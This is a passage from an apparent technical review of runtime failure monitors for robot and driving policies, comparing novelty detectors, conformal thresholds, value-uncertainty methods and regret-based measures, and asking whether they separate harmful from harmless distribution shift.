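Most of these experiments test transfer by holding out tasks, but that is only one way to test it, and held-out tasks can differ in how new they are. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) provides 3,180 labelled episodes with three levels of difficulty. The easiest level holds out single tasks, the next holds out new combinations of familiar parts, and the hardest holds out a complete skill.

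Monitors that read activations seem to perform much worse on new tasks when they have to decide early. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, scored several monitors on the first quarter of each episode. Across the four settings with both familiar and unseen tasks, a SAFE detector, which reads activations, averaged 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.65 on unseen ones. Their own monitor, which reads the policy's actions and a description of the task, averaged 0.76 and 0.74. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a monitor can learn to recognise its training tasks instead of failure.

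In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing on new kinds of shift. They trained a SAFE detector on ordinary simulated episodes and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered scenes and instructions. They then added episodes with distracting objects or reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. These additions do not cover the changes to camera, lighting and image noise that LIBERO-Plus also includes.

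The extra episodes helped. With the policy π0, both detectors caught practically every failure, so the published scores can be converted into approximate false alarm rates. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the ordinary detector flagged about 27% of successful episodes, and the detector with the extra data flagged about 13%. These results average over familiar and unfamiliar kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, so they do not show how much of the improvement carries over to the unfamiliar ones.

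The results on a real arm were much less convincing. Rajaprakash and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With the π0 policy, the ordinary detector averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds and the improved one averaged 0.54, but an alarm that always rings would score 0.73. A constant alarm gets a high F1 score when most episodes fail, as they did here, but neither detector matched it at any threshold tested. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector beat the constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77.

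Training on more kinds of shift did not reliably improve the detectors. When Rajaprakash and colleagues used a wider range of changes, including lighting, table textures and differently phrased instructions, the detectors generally did worse than when trained with only distracting objects and simple rewording. The amount of training stayed the same, so the detectors may have had too little training on each kind of change.

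## Can a monitor built only from successful runs tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty?

Collecting failures to train a monitor is slow and sometimes dangerous, because a robot may have to drop, spill or hit something for each example. Some monitors therefore learn only from successful runs and treat a large departure from them as a sign of failure. These monitors are essentially novelty detectors, so they may also react to harmless changes.

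At each time step, these monitors score how far the robot's observations or planned actions depart from those in successful runs, and they raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In this section, the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags.

### How successful runs set the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using extra successful runs that played no part in training the score. The simplest version takes the highest score from each of these N calibration runs and sorts the results from lowest to highest. For a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the value at position

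k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 runs and a false alarm rate of 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. A new successful run from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 20 runs, so it has a one in 20 chance of scoring highest and triggering a false alarm. With 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to k = 19, but there are only 18 scores. Using the largest of them as the threshold would give a false alarm rate of one in 19, or 5.3%, which is just over the limit. Only an infinite threshold can guarantee 5% with 18 runs, and with that threshold the monitor would never raise an alarm.

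The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set of 19 runs can make the threshold too low, which keeps the false alarm rate above 5% for as long as the robot uses that threshold. The chance that the rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

The guarantee is only that the monitor flags a new successful run with probability at most α, provided the run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. If α is 5%, a monitor that raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs, whatever the robot did, would meet the same guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that limiting misses would also require failed runs for calibration.

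The guarantee also doesn't cover successful runs under a harmless shift. If new lighting pushes every score above the threshold, the monitor will raise an alarm on every run even if the robot always succeeds, and the guarantee will still hold. Whether a monitor tolerates harmless changes therefore depends on the score it uses, and we have to test this by experiment.

### FAIL-Detect and its moving threshold

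Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores, most of them within a system called FAIL-Detect. Their own score, logpZO, was the most consistent. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. Here the network learns to turn observations from successful runs (image features and the robot's state) into random noise:

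1. In training, pair an observation O with a noise sample Z from a standard normal distribution. Choose a point between them, O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1, and train the network f to output the direction Z − O.
2. While the robot works, estimate the noise for a new observation in one step, as Z_O = O + f(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length of Z_O as the score.

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation gives an estimate that looks like ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one gives an improbably long estimate. A simpler explanation may fit the one-step version better. If noise and observations are paired at random, the network has no information about Z at s = 0, so its best estimate of Z is the average noise, which is zero. A well-trained network would then return roughly −O for familiar observations, making the score close to zero. A high score would mean that the network's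 estimate is poor because it wasn't trained on such observations. On either explanation, the score measures familiarity and contains no information about whether the task is going well.

Scores also rise and fall during a normal run, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes over time. One group of calibration runs provides the average score μ_t at each step t. For each run in a second group, the method finds the largest departure from this average, measured relative to a scale s_t, which can allow more room at steps where scores normally vary more. If h is the 95% quantile of these departures, the alarm threshold at step t is

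μ_t + h·s_t.

Each run contributes only its largest departure, so the 5% false alarm rate applies to the whole run and not to each step.

In several tests on real arms, the second group contained only 12 to 18 runs. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the largest departure can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most one in 13, or 7.7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar threshold and describes its error level as approximate because it omits the finite-sample correction.

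### Slipping nuts and green towels

The simulated tests of FAIL-Detect included placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. In the altered versions, the camera jumped up 10 centimetres partway through the run. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which score would do best.

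Many alarms coincided with a visible mistake, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper or both arms dropping the hammer. Successful runs rarely contain such events, so in these cases the novel event was also harmful. But an alarm raised as the nut slips is too late to prevent the slip.

The monitors did much worse when real robot arms started in unfamiliar conditions. In one task, two arms had to fold a towel that was crumpled at the start, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, they had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs. With thresholds set from ordinary successful runs, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run.

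Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable if the operator cares about speed and smoothness, but the performance measure should then include both from the start, so that harm is defined independently of the alarms meant to detect it.

Calibrating on successes from the new conditions improved the results, but for the crumpled towel this took 17 successes. At a success rate of about 60%, an operator would need roughly 28 runs to collect them, and about 11 would fail. The same policy failed in only 4% of its ordinary runs, so those failures alone would show that the change was harmful. The new threshold could still help catch individual failures later.

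### Requiring both novelty and uncertainty

Many policies can handle some unfamiliar scenes, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a measure of novelty with a measure of the policy's uncertainty in its choice of action. The paper's monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both measures are high.

FIPER measures novelty by random network distillation. Two networks receive the policy's embedding of the scene, a list of numbers produced by the policy's image encoder. One network has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on successful runs to match its outputs. The distance between their outputs, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes, is the novelty score, called RND-OE.

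The uncertainty measure, action-chunk entropy, uses the fact that these policies plan several actions at a time and can produce different plans from the same observation. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans and divides the possible gripper positions into cells. For each future step, it calculates

entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of plans that put the gripper in cell c, and then adds up the results over the steps. Suppose half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, each half ending in a single cell. The entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two cells are. If the plans spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute because it rises with the distance between two equally good routes.

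FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so one odd image is less likely to cause an alarm. Römer and colleagues also tried summing scores from the start of the run, but the alarms came late, and this method seemed to detect failures mostly because failed runs last longer.

FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with changes such as different block sizes or a different starting position for a chair. The table compares it with the FIPER paper's own version of logpZO.

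| Task | Failures caught, FIPER | Successes flagged, FIPER | Failures caught, logpZO | Successes flagged, logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 75% | 43% | 57% | 23% |
| Stacking blocks | 84% | 38% | 48% | 10% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 98% | 56% | 17% | 7% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 100% | 30% | 54% | 24% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 100% | 7% | 100% | 17% |
| Average | 91% | 35% | 55% | 16% |

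FIPER caught far more failures, and its correct alarms came after 30% of the maximum episode length on average. It also flagged about twice as many successful runs, so part of its advantage comes from raising alarms more readily. At these average rates, if 10 runs in 100 failed, FIPER would catch nine of them but also interrupt about 30 successful runs.

Requiring both signals made a large difference. Each cell in the next table shows the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes flagged.

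| Threshold | Alarm if both are high | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold, set for whole runs | 72%, 16% | 98%, 82% |
| Constant threshold, set for whole runs | 59%, 13% | 93%, 57% |
| Separate threshold for each step | 91%, 35% | 100%, 95% |

With an "either" rule and a separate threshold for each step, the monitor was nearly useless because it flagged 95% of successful runs. With the "both" rule, FIPER raises no alarm if a policy is confident but wrong in an unfamiliar scene, because the policy's entropy stays low.

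### What FIPER's results show about harmless changes

FIPER's main results use the separate threshold for each step, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. The guarantee covers the two whole-run thresholds, but these also flagged more successful runs than intended. They flagged 16% and 13% of successful runs, while the permitted rates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%.

Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only ordinary successes, and many of their test runs had altered conditions. They also used the same runs to train the novelty score and to set the thresholds, which probably made the thresholds too low. They had only ten calibration runs on the real tasks. By the formula above, that is enough for a finite constant threshold at a permitted rate of 10%, but not at any of the nine lower rates they tried.

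They also picked the window lengths and threshold type that worked best across the test tasks. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the choice depended on labelled failures, which a success-only monitor is supposed to do without. Accuracy on a new task could therefore be lower.

To check for false alarms about harmless novelty, Römer and colleagues compared average scores. Successful runs in altered conditions scored lower than failed runs in ordinary conditions, as they had hoped. But averages can differ even when the scores of many individual runs overlap. The two real tasks give more direct evidence because every test run had an altered start. FIPER flagged 30% of the ten successful rope runs and 7% of the roughly 13 successful chair runs, though these samples are small.

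Even these runs do not quite test a harmless shift. Pretzel folding succeeded only half the time under the altered conditions, and the changes to the sorting task lowered its success rate from 89% to 57%. Some runs still succeeded, but the shifts themselves were harmful. A proper test would use a change that leaves the success rate unchanged and count how often the monitor raises an alarm.

One of the rope changes also shows a limit on early warning. Römer and colleagues twisted the rope around its own axis. The twist is not visible in the first image, only later, when the robot puts down one end and the rope springs back.

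Time-dependent thresholds can cause another kind of false alarm. If a robot misses an object and grasps it on the second attempt, everything afterwards happens later than in the calibration runs. The scores may then exceed the threshold even though the robot will succeed.

### Checking whether the scene responds as expected

A robot can also fail while each camera image looks normal on its own. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FoMo-FD, a monitor that checks how the scene changes over several steps. It uses a world model, a network that learns what normally follows from a situation and a set of commands. The model receives features from four recent images and the next four commands, and learns the distribution of image features at the end of those four steps. FoMo-FD then uses flow matching,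 much as logpZO does, to score how unusual the observed features are.

FoMo-FD was tested on two simulated and two real surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Each task had 19 successful runs for calibration, so the threshold was the highest score among them. The test set contained 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. With the camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD caught 95.6% of failures and flagged 2.5% of successes. Without the commands as input, it caught 83.4% of failures.

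The adapted version of logpZO caught 61.9% at the same false alarm rate, and action-chunk entropy caught 29.4% with no false alarms. The difference was largest when the experimenters made the gripper drift sideways while it carried a ring. FoMo-FD caught all 20 of these failures, and the other two caught none.

The choice of score mattered as much as the world model. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a world model's uncertainty about its prediction as the score. When Huang and colleagues adapted that idea to their model, it caught only 4.1% of failures with the wrist camera. This score can miss failures because a model's uncertainty can be low even when its prediction is very different from what happens.

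The camera's position also mattered, as FoMo-FD caught 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera farther away. The experimenters induced most of the failures, and the wrist-camera monitor caught 98.7% of these, compared with 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced by itself.

The successful test runs contained no deliberate disturbance, so the 2.5% false alarm rate applies only to ordinary conditions. When the experimenters added blood droplets and blur to the camera images, FoMo-FD caught all 40 of the resulting failures, on average 0.07 seconds after the labelled onset. An alarm that fast is probably a reaction to the blood in the image rather than to anything the robot did wrong. FoMo-FD might therefore also flag a robot that coped with the blood, but we can't tell because every test run with blood failed.

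FoMo-FD might tolerate a change that is present throughout a run. A new tablecloth, for example, would appear in both the earlier images and the later one, so the difference between them could still look normal. Huang and colleagues suspect that a similar effect made their monitor miss unusual starting positions with the fixed camera. They did not test harmless changes of this kind, though, and an unfamiliar background could also make the world model's predictions worse.

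### When a monitor flags every run

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested FAIL-Detect on a robot that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. It tried five of FAIL-Detect's scores with two kinds of policy, and all ten combinations flagged every run, both in simulation and on a real arm. Fewer than four in ten of the simulated runs failed, so more than six in ten of the alarms in simulation were false.

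Shangguan and colleagues conclude that novelty detectors struggle with fast motion, which may be true but doesn't fully explain the result. A properly calibrated threshold should flag only about 5% of ordinary successes, however fast the robot moves or however poor the score is. If the monitor flagged all of them, either the calibration runs differed from the test runs or the threshold was set incorrectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that calibration can fail in practice than that success-only monitors can't handle fast motion.

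Their own monitor, PREFAIL, learns from labelled failures, so it is not a success-only method. It tracks how the object moves relative to the tray, and in simulation it caught 99.5% of failures with almost no false alarms. Its labels are also useful for judging other monitors. The experimenters replayed each failing run with emergency stops at different times to find the last moment at which stopping would have saved the object. An alarm after that moment counts as an error, even if the object has not yet fallen. By this measure, the FAIL-Detect alarms came far too early, after only 8% to 30% of the time available for a useful stop.

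### Policies that perform many tasks

A monitor for a multi-task policy has to accept much more variety. *SAFE* reports that logpZO and random network distillation, which did well with single-task policies, overfitted to the training tasks when one monitor had to cover several. *VLAConf* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the new scenes and instructions that a general-purpose policy routinely meets, which a monitor can easily wrongly flag as anomalies.

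A monitor could track task progress instead of familiarity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) estimates progress from the policy's activations, trains the estimator only on ordinary data, and treats a stall as a warning. This method's AUROC was 0.80 on one group of tasks and 0.83 on another group held out from the supervised detectors. A SAFE detector trained on examples of unfamiliar states scored 0.94 on the held-out group. However, these scores measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar states rather than failures, so a monitor would lose points for correctly ignoring a harmless novelty.

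### Do the policy's features ignore irrelevant changes?

Römer and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer false alarms from a monitor that uses the policy's embeddings instead of raw images. The image encoder is trained with the policy, so it should discard details that don't affect the task. In their experiments, random network distillation worked much better on embeddings than on images. But in the camera-change tests of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, random network distillation on embeddings (RND-OE) still flagged most successful episodes.

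*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) shows more directly that ordinary training can leave irrelevant details in a policy's features. A simulated robot learned to put a red block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations. The colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after the 100th and 200th demonstrations. Majumdar then ran a shift detector on the data in their original order. The detector compares each new example with its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones and uses the betting method described earlier, so its wealth grows if the data change.

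The detector's wealth rose sharply after the colour change, both for the raw images and for the features of a normally trained policy. That policy performed almost perfectly on all three colour combinations, so the detector was reacting to a harmless change. The features still encoded the table's colour, even though the robot didn't need that information.

But the policy's performance dropped sharply when Majumdar changed the table and bowl to a much greener combination. A detail can be irrelevant to the task and still affect a policy that has learned to depend on it. An alarm would have been correct for the greener table but not for the small changes in training. The features contained the colour in both cases, so the colour's presence alone could not show how much change the policy would tolerate.

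Majumdar's solution, deceptive risk minimisation, changes how the policy learns by adding the detector's wealth to the training loss. This penalises features that reveal when the colours changed. The resulting features no longer triggered the detector, and the policy kept working with the greener table. A monitor that uses these features should raise fewer false alarms about colour, although Majumdar did not test them in a failure monitor.

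The method can remove only the kinds of variation that occur in training. The demonstrations varied the blue and green in the table and bowl but not the red, so Majumdar warns that a redder table could still cause trouble. The method also requires the engineer to keep the data in the order it was collected, which training programs usually shuffle.

Even perfectly filtered features would not reveal a harmful change that the policy's camera cannot see, such as the wind in the drone trials.

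## Do value estimates show which changes matter?

The success-only monitors mostly score how familiar a situation is. A value function instead estimates how well the robot will do from its current state, so it might distinguish a strange but harmless state from a dangerous one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error on rewards, often learns a value function alongside the policy, so many robots already have one.

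The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onwards if it keeps following its policy. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected total if the robot first takes action a and then follows its policy. It obeys the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected V(s′),

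where s′ is the next state. The expected return J is the average of V over the starting states. A fall in J is therefore harm, measured in reward instead of cost.

### Weighing a change by where it leads

Suppose that the policy and the reward stay the same and only the dynamics change, meaning the probabilities of reaching each next state. Then

J_after − J_before = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [E_after V(s′) − E_before V(s′)].

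Here V is the value function from before the change, and E_before and E_after are averages over the next state under the old and new dynamics. The outer average covers the states and actions the robot visits after the change, with later visits discounted.

To see why, suppose the new dynamics apply for the first k steps and the old ones apply after that. Extending the new dynamics by one more step changes only where that step leads, and the old V gives the value of each state it could lead to. Adding up the resulting changes in value over all steps gives the formula.

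Suppose a breeze changes where a drone ends up 20% of the time in one situation, which makes up 0.1 of the drone's discounted visits. If the breeze moves the drone from one open gap to another, and both have a value of 8, the expected next value stays the same and so does the return. If the breeze moves it from a gap with a value of 8 to a spot near an obstacle with a value of 2, the expected next value falls by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. With γ = 0.9, γ/(1 − γ) is 9, so the return falls by 9 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.08. A detector that only measures how much probability has moved would give both breezes the same score.

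The formula doesn't cover changes that affect performance by altering the policy's choice of action, such as a moved camera that makes the robot reach for the wrong place.

In principle, a monitor can also use values to warn of a problem during an episode. After t steps, it adds the discounted rewards so far to γᵗV(s_t). If nothing has changed, this sum stays at V(s₀) on average. Suppose the drone starts at a value of 8, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state with a value of 2. With γ = 0.9, the sum drops to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which can warn of a problem before the drone hits anything if the estimate of 2 is accurate.

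### Disagreement among value networks

Early work measured an easier quantity, the disagreement among several value estimates. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier et al. (2019) trained an agent to walk from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half. Its network had ten outputs, each learning Q from a different random part of the data. At every stage of training, the outputs disagreed more in a grid with the start and target sides swapped than in the original grid. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, did not reliably separate the two grids.

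A follow-up by Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the alarm threshold one standard deviation above the average disagreement in training. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of ordinary inputs would exceed that threshold. The agent's return tended to fall as disagreement rose, but the experiment raised disagreement by making the environments less and less like the training ones. Novelty and harm therefore probably increased together, so the result is weak evidence that the score tracks harm specifically. The method also assumes that disagreement is highest where training data are sparse, which makes it a novelty score computed on a value network.

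### Uncertainty about value is not a fall in value

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, give a formula that helps to separate the two. Their system trains several critics, which are networks that estimate Q. If μ is the mean of the critics' estimates, σ² is their variance and Q_new is the true value in the new conditions, the critics' average squared error is

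σ² + (μ − Q_new)².

A monitor can compute σ² without outcome data, but it can't compute the other term, because Q_new is unknown. Suppose two critics estimate 7.9 and 8.1, and a change has lowered the true value from 8 to 2. The variance is only 0.01, although the mean estimate is wrong by 6. If the critics instead estimate 4 and 12 and the true value is still 8, the variance is 16, although the change has done no harm. High variance shows that some critics are wrong, but they may have been just as wrong before the change.

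Disagreement can also miss a change completely. A walking robot on an oily floor may have the same posture and speed as in training, so its critics receive familiar inputs and agree. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) make this objection to value uncertainty in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector learns which states normally follow one another and raises an alarm at improbable transitions, so it could detect the effect of the oil. However, they define a shift by transition probabilities alone, so the harmless breeze would also count as one. Based on the return formula, one could combine the two approaches by estimating how the transitions have changed and then weighting each change by value.

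### Uncertainty that looks ahead

Value uncertainty has one clear advantage over ordinary novelty, because it can be high even in a familiar state if the policy is about to do something the training data never covered. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which the recorded data contain only one action. If a policy takes an untried action in the third state, the policy's value is already uncertain in the first.

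Their method, UVU, measures this uncertainty without training a whole ensemble:

1. Create a network g with random weights that never change, and treat its output as a made-up value function.
2. Calculate the rewards for which g would be the correct value function, which are g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′).
3. Train a second network, u, to learn values from these rewards on the recorded data, and use (u − g)² as the uncertainty.

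If the data cover everything the policy will do, the network u can recover g. If they don't, the rewards don't fully determine g, and the two networks differ. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared difference between u and g equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value networks.

They tested UVU in a grid world where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but failed systematically at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. At the start of each test, the agent could reject some colours, then attempted one of the rest. The table shows the average return for different ways of choosing which colours to reject.

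| Basis for rejecting tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Disagreement among 35 value networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Zanger and colleagues built the test so that recognising familiar inputs would not be enough, since most combinations of task and grid appeared somewhere in the data. UVU matched the large ensemble and roughly doubled the return of random rejection. Basic random network distillation did worse than random rejection, which fits the test's design.

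This is good evidence that value uncertainty can identify tasks a policy has not properly learned. It is weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the rules of the grid world never changed. The agent was also likely to fail where it lacked data, but a robot in a new building may have uncertain value estimates for many tasks it would do well.

### Must every change in dynamics change the critic?

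Danesh and colleagues claim a much stronger link between dynamics and value. According to their Proposition 4.3, any change in a physical parameter such as mass or friction, if it goes beyond the training range, must change Q by at least

γ(L_R + L_T‖Q‖) / (1 + γ) × size of the parameter change.

L_R and L_T limit how quickly the reward and the dynamics can vary, and ‖Q‖ measures how steeply Q varies between states. If this were true, every change in dynamics would change the value, so the breeze could not be harmless.

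The proof uses the Bellman operator, which takes any estimate of Q and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Danesh and colleagues apply the old and new operators to the new Q and use the triangle inequality to show, correctly, that the gap between the old and new Q is at least the difference between the two results, divided by 1 + γ. But they then replace that difference with an upper bound from another lemma, which doesn't give a valid lower bound on the gap. For example, if a gap is at least x and x is at most 5, the gap could still be less than 5, because x could be 0.

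For the harmless breeze, x is 0. Moving probability between two states that each have a value of 8 leaves every expected next value unchanged, so the old Q also satisfies the new Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so Q hasn't changed anywhere. The proposition requires a change greater than zero, so it is false.

Danesh and colleagues also derive a limit in the other direction from the same lemma. If the dynamics vary smoothly with the parameter, a small change in the parameter can change Q only a little. This helps identify harmless changes, but they warn that contact between a robot and its surroundings can break the smoothness assumption. For example, raising a doorstep slightly may make no difference until it is high enough to catch the robot's foot.

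Their detector can work without the proposition because they train the critics to disagree. They collect extra simulated data with altered masses or friction, and add a term to the training loss that pushes each critic away from a consistent answer on those data. So the critics learn to disagree about the changes the engineer chose, whether or not those changes lower the return.

In a simulated four-legged robot with a heavier body, disagreement fell and return rose over three rounds of retraining. Danesh and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a good proxy for performance. But retraining on a wider range of masses should both lower disagreement and raise return, so the correlation doesn't show that disagreement can be used to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones when the policy is fixed.

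They also used the method to decide when a policy was ready for ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and measured the critics' disagreement on those recordings. For a policy trained with up to 1 kilogram of added or removed mass, the disagreement exceeded the threshold, although the policy walked stably in simulation. After retraining with up to 3 kilograms, the policy passed and then completed every 60-second trial on three surfaces, including with a 3-kilogram load. The rejected policy wasn't tested in these trials, so they don't show whether it would have failed.

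### Task progress as a substitute for value

VLAs usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so they often have no critic. But if the only reward comes when the task is finished, the value of a state on a successful run depends on how much time remains. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, whose stall detector was mentioned earlier, estimates this remaining time from the activations of the VLA π0.5. A linear formula predicts the fraction of the run left with an R² of 0.95 on ordinary data.

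The monitor compares this prediction with the number of steps elapsed. If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain after 60. If the prediction from the activations is that 70% remains, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm once this gap passes a threshold.

The experimenters added noise, blur, a colour shift or an obstruction to the camera images partway through simulated runs. The table compares the AUROC of the progress monitor with that of a SAFE detector, which was trained on labelled examples of altered runs.

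| Test | Progress monitor | SAFE detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks, each decision | 0.833 | 0.935 |
| Unseen tasks, whole episodes | 0.851 | 0.917 |
| Unseen alterations, each decision | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| Unseen alterations, whole episodes | 0.960 | 0.894 |

The progress monitor seems to handle new kinds of alteration better, probably because it never learned what any particular alteration looks like. But these scores measure how well it detects altered runs, not failures.

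Progress is also measured as elapsed time in successful demonstrations, so a robot that works slowly but correctly could trigger a false alarm. Missed failures are more worrying. When the experimenters changed the fruit named in the instruction, the policy still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. The progress estimate also barely changed under swapped instructions, so a monitor built on it would probably show normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit. Retraining the estimator on swapped instructions made it respond to them, but its R² on ordinary data dropped to 0.33.

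### Prediction errors that affect the plan

Harm can be measured more directly in self-driving cars, because their planners already calculate costs. A typical system predicts how other road users will move, scores possible plans against those predictions and picks one with a low cost. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) uses these costs to judge whether a wrong prediction matters. Suppose the system predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. The prediction is wrong if the car turns away, but this lowers the cost, whereas cutting in front raises it.

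Their detector samples predicted futures and calculates the cost of each. It raises an alarm if the car's observed cost is higher than nearly all the predicted ones. The cost includes distance and time to collision, so it can rise before an accident.

The method has upper limits on its false alarm rate and its miss rate, but the two limits always add up to 100%, so they can't both be low. Suppose an anomaly is a cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, and the detector raises an alarm only when the observed cost is at least as high as all 59 sampled costs. The false alarm rate is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, but the limit on the miss rate is 95.2%. Both errors are also defined by the predicted distribution rather than by harm. A version designed to miss at most 5% of such anomalies missed 13.9% of the cases that a person had labelled as harmful.

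The experiments were more encouraging than the guarantees. The detector's AUROC was 0.946 on 2,568 short stretches of driving, 3.5% of which contained a harmful prediction error. A baseline that flagged improbable movements scored 0.693. Two of Greenberg and Mannor's tests, which also use costs, scored 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the improvement over the baseline seems to come from using costs at all. At its best threshold, the detector caught about 92% of the harmful errors and flagged 8.4% of the other stretches. Because harmful errors were rare, roughly seven in ten alarms would be false.

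The detector also does not flag danger that the system predicted correctly. If drivers in a new city are aggressive and the predictions reflect this, the expected cost may be much higher than in training even though no observed cost is surprising.

### When the value estimate itself fails

Learned values are least reliable in states unlike the training data, because the critic has to extrapolate there. These are also the states where accurate values matter most for monitoring. Suppose the drone has never been near this kind of obstacle, and its critic gives the spot a value of 8 instead of 2. The return formula then gives a loss of zero for the harmful breeze, when the true loss is 1.08. Several critics can make the same mistake, so low disagreement between them doesn't guarantee that the value is accurate. Values can also be wrong in familiar states, because they are based on how episodes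 unfolded in training, and the rest of the current episode may unfold differently.

The driving detector has the same weakness, since its predicted costs depend on predictions that may be poor in new conditions. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, tested it on 96 simulated driving scenarios, and it flagged every one. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from the recorded human drivers used to train the prediction model. This would have made the predicted costs so inaccurate that every observed cost looked abnormal.

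Their alternative is regret, the reward of the best action in hindsight minus the reward of the action the car took. Both rewards are based on what the other road users actually did, so a poor prediction model can't distort the comparison. A large prediction error about a distant car causes no regret if the planner would have chosen the same action with a correct prediction. Only 35% of the scenarios with the largest prediction errors were also among those with the highest regret.

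Raw regret can be hard to compare between situations. It was 11.4 when the car changed lanes and collided, but 11.7 when the car swerved sharply to avoid traffic. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities by dividing each action's exp(reward) by the sum over all actions. The new regret is the probability of the best action minus that of the chosen one. It was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve, a more sensible order.

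Retraining the prediction model on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret reduced the collision cost in difficult test scenarios from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenarios. There were only three difficult test scenarios, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The car can't calculate regret in time for a warning, because the calculation depends on what everyone did next. Nakamura and colleagues also always select the top fifth of scenarios by regret, so being selected doesn't show that a scenario was harmful. Regret also measures only avoidable losses. If a car on ice would have slid into the vehicle ahead whatever its planner chose, its regret is zero, even though the ice has made driving much more dangerous.

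## Do the policy's own actions show which changes matter?

Moving the camera changes the policy's images but not the mug, the table or the arm, so it can lower the robot's return only if it changes the policy's actions. The return formula for changed dynamics doesn't cover such cases, but they suggest monitoring the policy's actions instead of its images as another way to ignore harmless novelty.

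### Two factors

Suppose a change affects only what the robot observes, and the policy always gives the same action for the same observation. Then

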